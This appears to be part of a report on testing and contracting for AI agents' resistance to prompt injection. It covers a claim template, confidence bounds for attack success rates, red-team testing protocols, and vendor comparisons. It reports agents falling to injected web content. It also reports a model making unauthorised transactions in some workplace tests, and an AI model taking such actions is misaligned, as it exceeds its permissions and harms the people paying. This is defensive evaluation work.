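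The template adopts additions that two surveys recommend. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) recommends reporting results for several different numbers of attempts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends reporting false alarms and results against both fixed and adaptive attackers. It also recommends that tests of attacks that persist between sessions include at least five session changes between the injection and its effect. Teasel's testers cleared its memory before every attempt, so its claim doesn't cover such attacks.

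Questionnaires for buyers tend to be broader. According to the vendor Glacis, the 2024 edition of SIG, a standard questionnaire for suppliers, has more than 600 questions in 21 risk categories, including a new one for AI. A form that long covers a supplier's whole security programme, so a buyer could attach the one-page claim to it. Adversa AI's rating method is meant to help buyers compare agents "only where the comparison is structurally meaningful". Help Net Security reports that Adversa AI recommends buying only agents with documented and tested sandboxing, and estimates that such sandboxing cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6. That estimate comes from a scoring model, so it can't replace a rate measured in a test or a guarantee about a named action.

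### A published claim in the template

Anthropic reports in its September card that with auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios. This is one of the most detailed claims any developer has published, but it leaves several of the template's fields blank.

| Field | What the card supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No successes in 110 scenarios with 10 attempts at each | A confidence bound |
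| Tested configuration | Final version of the model, in Claude Cowork with auto mode; thinking on, high effort; Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 may take over | Versions of the safeguards; system prompt; permissions |
| Threat model | Attacks in web pages, which the agent always encounters | The attacker's goals and knowledge of the user |
| Attacker's effort | Professional red-teamers; 10 attempts per scenario | Number of people, hours and pay |
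| Tests | Environments kept out of training; attacks written against Opus 4.7 | An attacker who adapts to Fable 5.1 |
| Results | With auto mode, 0 of 1,100 attempts; without safeguards, 29 attempts in 10 scenarios | Results for first attempts; the judge's errors |
| Severity | All successful attacks were in "low-severity scenarios" | The harm in each |
| Usefulness | Blank | Tasks completed, false alarms, delay |
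| Design guarantees | Blank | The word "none", if there are none |
| Tester and funding | An internal test | Who employed the red-teamers and on what terms |
| Dates | Month of publication | Dates of the tests; expiry |
| Refuting result | Blank | An outcome that would refute the claim |

A buyer can calculate the missing bound from the counts. The claim then becomes "In Claude Cowork with auto mode, attacks written against Opus 4.7 break at most 2.7% of browser scenarios like these within ten attempts, at 95% confidence." This is weaker than "no attack succeeded", mainly because the attacks were written against Opus 4.7. Anthropic could also state a result that would refute the claim, such as attacks breaking seven or more of 110 new scenarios.

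The configuration row deserves the most attention. Without safeguards, an older model took over in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successes. Attackers therefore succeeded in about 12% of those attempts, but in only about 0.9% of the attempts where Fable 5.1 handled the whole session. A customer whose work often triggers the classifiers, such as a security company, could face a rate much higher than the 2.64% average.

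The claim would also have expired before a 90-day limit, because Anthropic released a new version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, less than 90 days after the September card.

Some critics will say it is too early to standardise, because the field might settle on the wrong measure. Anthropic's coding results are good evidence for this. Without safeguards specific to prompt injection, Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older version of Shade, with attacks succeeding in 2.68% of attempts compared with 9.26%. Against the stronger version, Opus 5 did worse, at 90.93% compared with 56.87%. A standard that named the older attacker in the summer would have ranked the two products the wrong way round for anyone facing the stronger one.

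Different tests can also rank the same products in opposite orders. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, so Luna did best. In Gray Swan's test, Luna was the easiest of the three to attack, and Sol the hardest.

These reversals are a reason to standardise the fields and leave their contents open. The template requires a vendor to name the attacker and its version but doesn't specify which attacker to use. Even the fields could become outdated. "Scenario" is a clear unit for an agent that does one task at a time, but may not suit a team of agents that works continuously for weeks. So any body that adopts a template should set a date for revising it.

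### How a buyer can refute the claim

Teasel's vendor claims that at most 1% of attacks succeed when the attacker tries each scenario once. A buyer checks this by drawing 500 scenarios at random from the 5,400 that the vendor didn't use, running the stated attacker once on each, and counting the successes.

The buyer then calculates a lower confidence bound, which is the lowest true rate still compatible with the results. If 12 of the 500 attempts succeed, the observed rate is 2.4% and the lower 95% bound is about 1.4%. Because that bound is above 1%, the buyer can reject the claim at that level of confidence. If the true rate were 1%, 12 or more successes would occur in only about one test in 200.

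If seven of the 500 attempts succeed, the observed rate is 1.4%, which is above the claimed maximum of 1%. This doesn't refute the claim, because the lower bound is about 0.7%, and a product with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce seven or more successes nearly one time in four. It doesn't confirm the claim either, because the upper bound is about 2.6%. To confirm "at most 1%" with 500 attempts, the buyer would have to see no more than one success.

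The template sets ten successes as the refuting result because ten is the smallest number that puts the lower bound above 1%. The table shows how often a test of this size would refute the claim.

| True rate | Chance of ten or more successes in 500 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 1.5% | 22% |
| 2% | 54% |
| 3% | 93% |

The test rarely rejects an honest vendor's claim, but it misses a true rate of 2% nearly half the time. With 1,000 scenarios and a threshold of 16 successes, the buyer would catch that rate about 85% of the time.

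The calculation assumes 500 separate scenarios, because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Like the vendor, the buyer should fix the number of attempts in advance.

Vendors will tune their products to the template. The rule for drawing Teasel's scenarios is public, so the vendor could train the next version on all 6,000 combinations. The claimed rate might then be accurate for those scenarios but a poor guide to others. To check, the buyer can build another 100 scenarios from web pages its own staff use. If attackers succeed in one of the 500 public scenarios and 12 of the 100 private ones, the claim is still accurate, because it covers only the public kind, but the buyer should rely on the private result. Some tuning is welcome. If the rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts fall and the product still completes as many tasks, the vendor has improved it, at least against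 that attacker.

### When the buyer's setup differs from the vendor's

Buyers seldom run an agent exactly as the vendor tested it, so how to interpret 12 successful attacks in 500 attempts depends on whether the difference in setup helped the attacker.

| Difference in the buyer's test | What 12 successes mean |
|---|---|
| A weaker attacker, or stricter settings that can only make attacks harder | The claim is false, because the stated attacker should have done at least as well |
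| A stronger attacker, or more practice runs | The claim may be true, but it doesn't cover the attackers this buyer expects |
| A safeguard off, or an extra tool or permission | The claim may be true, but the buyer needs a rate for its own configuration |
| A different system prompt, reasoning setting or mix of tasks | Nobody can say without another test |

The case in the last row is common because some settings, such as thinking, can move the rate in either direction. The buyer may be able to settle the matter by rerunning only the 12 successful attacks, once each, in the same scenarios but in the vendor's configuration. If at least ten succeed, the claim is false, and the buyer need not rerun the other 488 attacks because they could only add successes. If fewer than ten succeed, the buyer has to run the rest before drawing a conclusion.

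Even if the claim isn't disproved, the buyer has a problem if its own setup is weaker than the one the vendor tested. The buyer can ask the vendor to test that weaker setup and issue a second claim, or change its settings to match the tested ones. VentureBeat advises buyers to set a pass threshold for their own test and not to use any agent that exceeds it, which is sensible whether or not the vendor's claim was true.

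### Choosing between two vendors

Suppose two invented vendors, Alder and Birch, complete the template using the same attacker and the same 2,000 scenarios.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken on the first attempt | 2 (0.1%) | 20 (1.0%) |
| Scenarios broken within 100 attempts | 300 (15%) | 50 (2.5%) |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 90% | 82% |
| Payments | The model has instructions to ask the user first | The payment server blocks any payment unless the user has approved the payee and amount |

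A market-research firm wants an agent to read public web pages, and gives it no private data or means of payment. Most injections the agent encounters are aimed at any agent that reads the page, so each gets one attempt. If the agent encounters 1,000 of these in a year, the firm can expect one successful attack with Alder and ten with Birch. If each costs $500 to clean up, the expected yearly cost is $500 with Alder and $5,000 with Birch. Alder also completes more tasks, so it is the better choice.

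An accounts department wants an agent to pay invoices that arrive by email. It expects 20 determined attackers a year, each sending 100 messages. On average, three would succeed against Alder and 0.5 against Birch. If each success against Alder leads to a false payment of $40,000, the expected annual loss is $120,000. With Birch, an attacker can't trigger a payment and can at most corrupt a record, which costs $500 to fix, so the expected loss is at most $250. Even if a flaw in Birch's guarantee let each success cause a false payment, the expected loss would be $20,000, a sixth of Alder's. The department should choose Birch and accept that it completes fewer tasks.

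If a buyer faces both kinds of attack and every successful attack does equal harm, Alder is better only when one-off attempts outnumber determined attackers by more than about 14 to 1. This ratio is the 12.5-point difference in one row of the table (15% − 2.5%) divided by the 0.9-point difference in the other (1.0% − 0.1%). Few buyers know this ratio precisely for their own agent, but they can often tell which kind of attack to worry about. The Frontier Model Forum notes that agents dealing with public channels are more exposed to untrusted inputs than those working inside an organisation. A public-facing agent with access to money therefore needs good results in both rows.

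Alder's instruction to ask first should not count as a guarantee. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. The model made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of cases without a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, and in 4.3% with the policy, which is the default for users. The policy lowered the rate much more for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 38.0% to 7.4%. But in both cases the policy worked only when the model followed it, whereas Birch's server makes the check outside the model.

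### Contract wording

VentureBeat recommends that requests for bids require testing by an adaptive attacker and by someone outside the company. The clauses below cover what happens after the purchase. In them, Schedule 1 of the contract contains the completed template, and Schedule 2 lists the changes that require a new test. A lawyer would need to adapt the clauses to local law.

**Re-testing.** "The Vendor warrants that the claim in Schedule 1 is accurate. The Buyer may re-test it every 90 days and after any change listed in Schedule 2, using the stated protocol and 500 scenarios the Vendor has not seen. The Vendor permits these attacks and will apply the same safeguards to the test accounts as to other customers' accounts. If ten or more attempts succeed, the Vendor may require a second test with 500 new scenarios within 30 days. If ten or more succeed again, or the Vendor does not require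 a second test, the Buyer may end this agreement and recover the fees for the remaining term. One unapproved payment breaches the guarantee in Schedule 1, whatever the result of any other test."

The second test protects the vendor from failing by chance. In a year of four tests, a product with a true rate of exactly 1% has about a 12% chance of failing at least one, but only about a 0.4% chance of failing both a test and its repeat. A product with a true rate of 3% would still fail both 87% of the time.

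**Notice of regressions.** "The Vendor will notify the Buyer within five working days if any test shows a rate above the upper bound in Schedule 1, or if it changes the model, a fallback model, a safeguard or a default setting. The notice will give the old and new counts and name the affected surface. The Vendor may withhold the details of an attack until it has fixed the weakness, but for no longer than 30 days."

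The clause mentions fallback models because otherwise a vendor could change the model that handles many of a customer's requests without changing the product's name.

**Right to publish.** "The Buyer and its testers may publish the protocol, dates and counts of any re-test, whatever the result. They will send the results to the Vendor 14 days before publication and include the Vendor's reply of up to 300 words. They will withhold the text of working attacks for 90 days. No other term of the Vendor's licence or usage policy limits this right."

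Vendors may resist the third clause most, because a single customer's test could hurt sales to other customers. A buyer who can't get the clause could settle for the right to share results with other customers in confidence. A small business that has to accept standard terms will probably get none of the three clauses, but it can still send the blank template to several vendors and see which ones fill it in.
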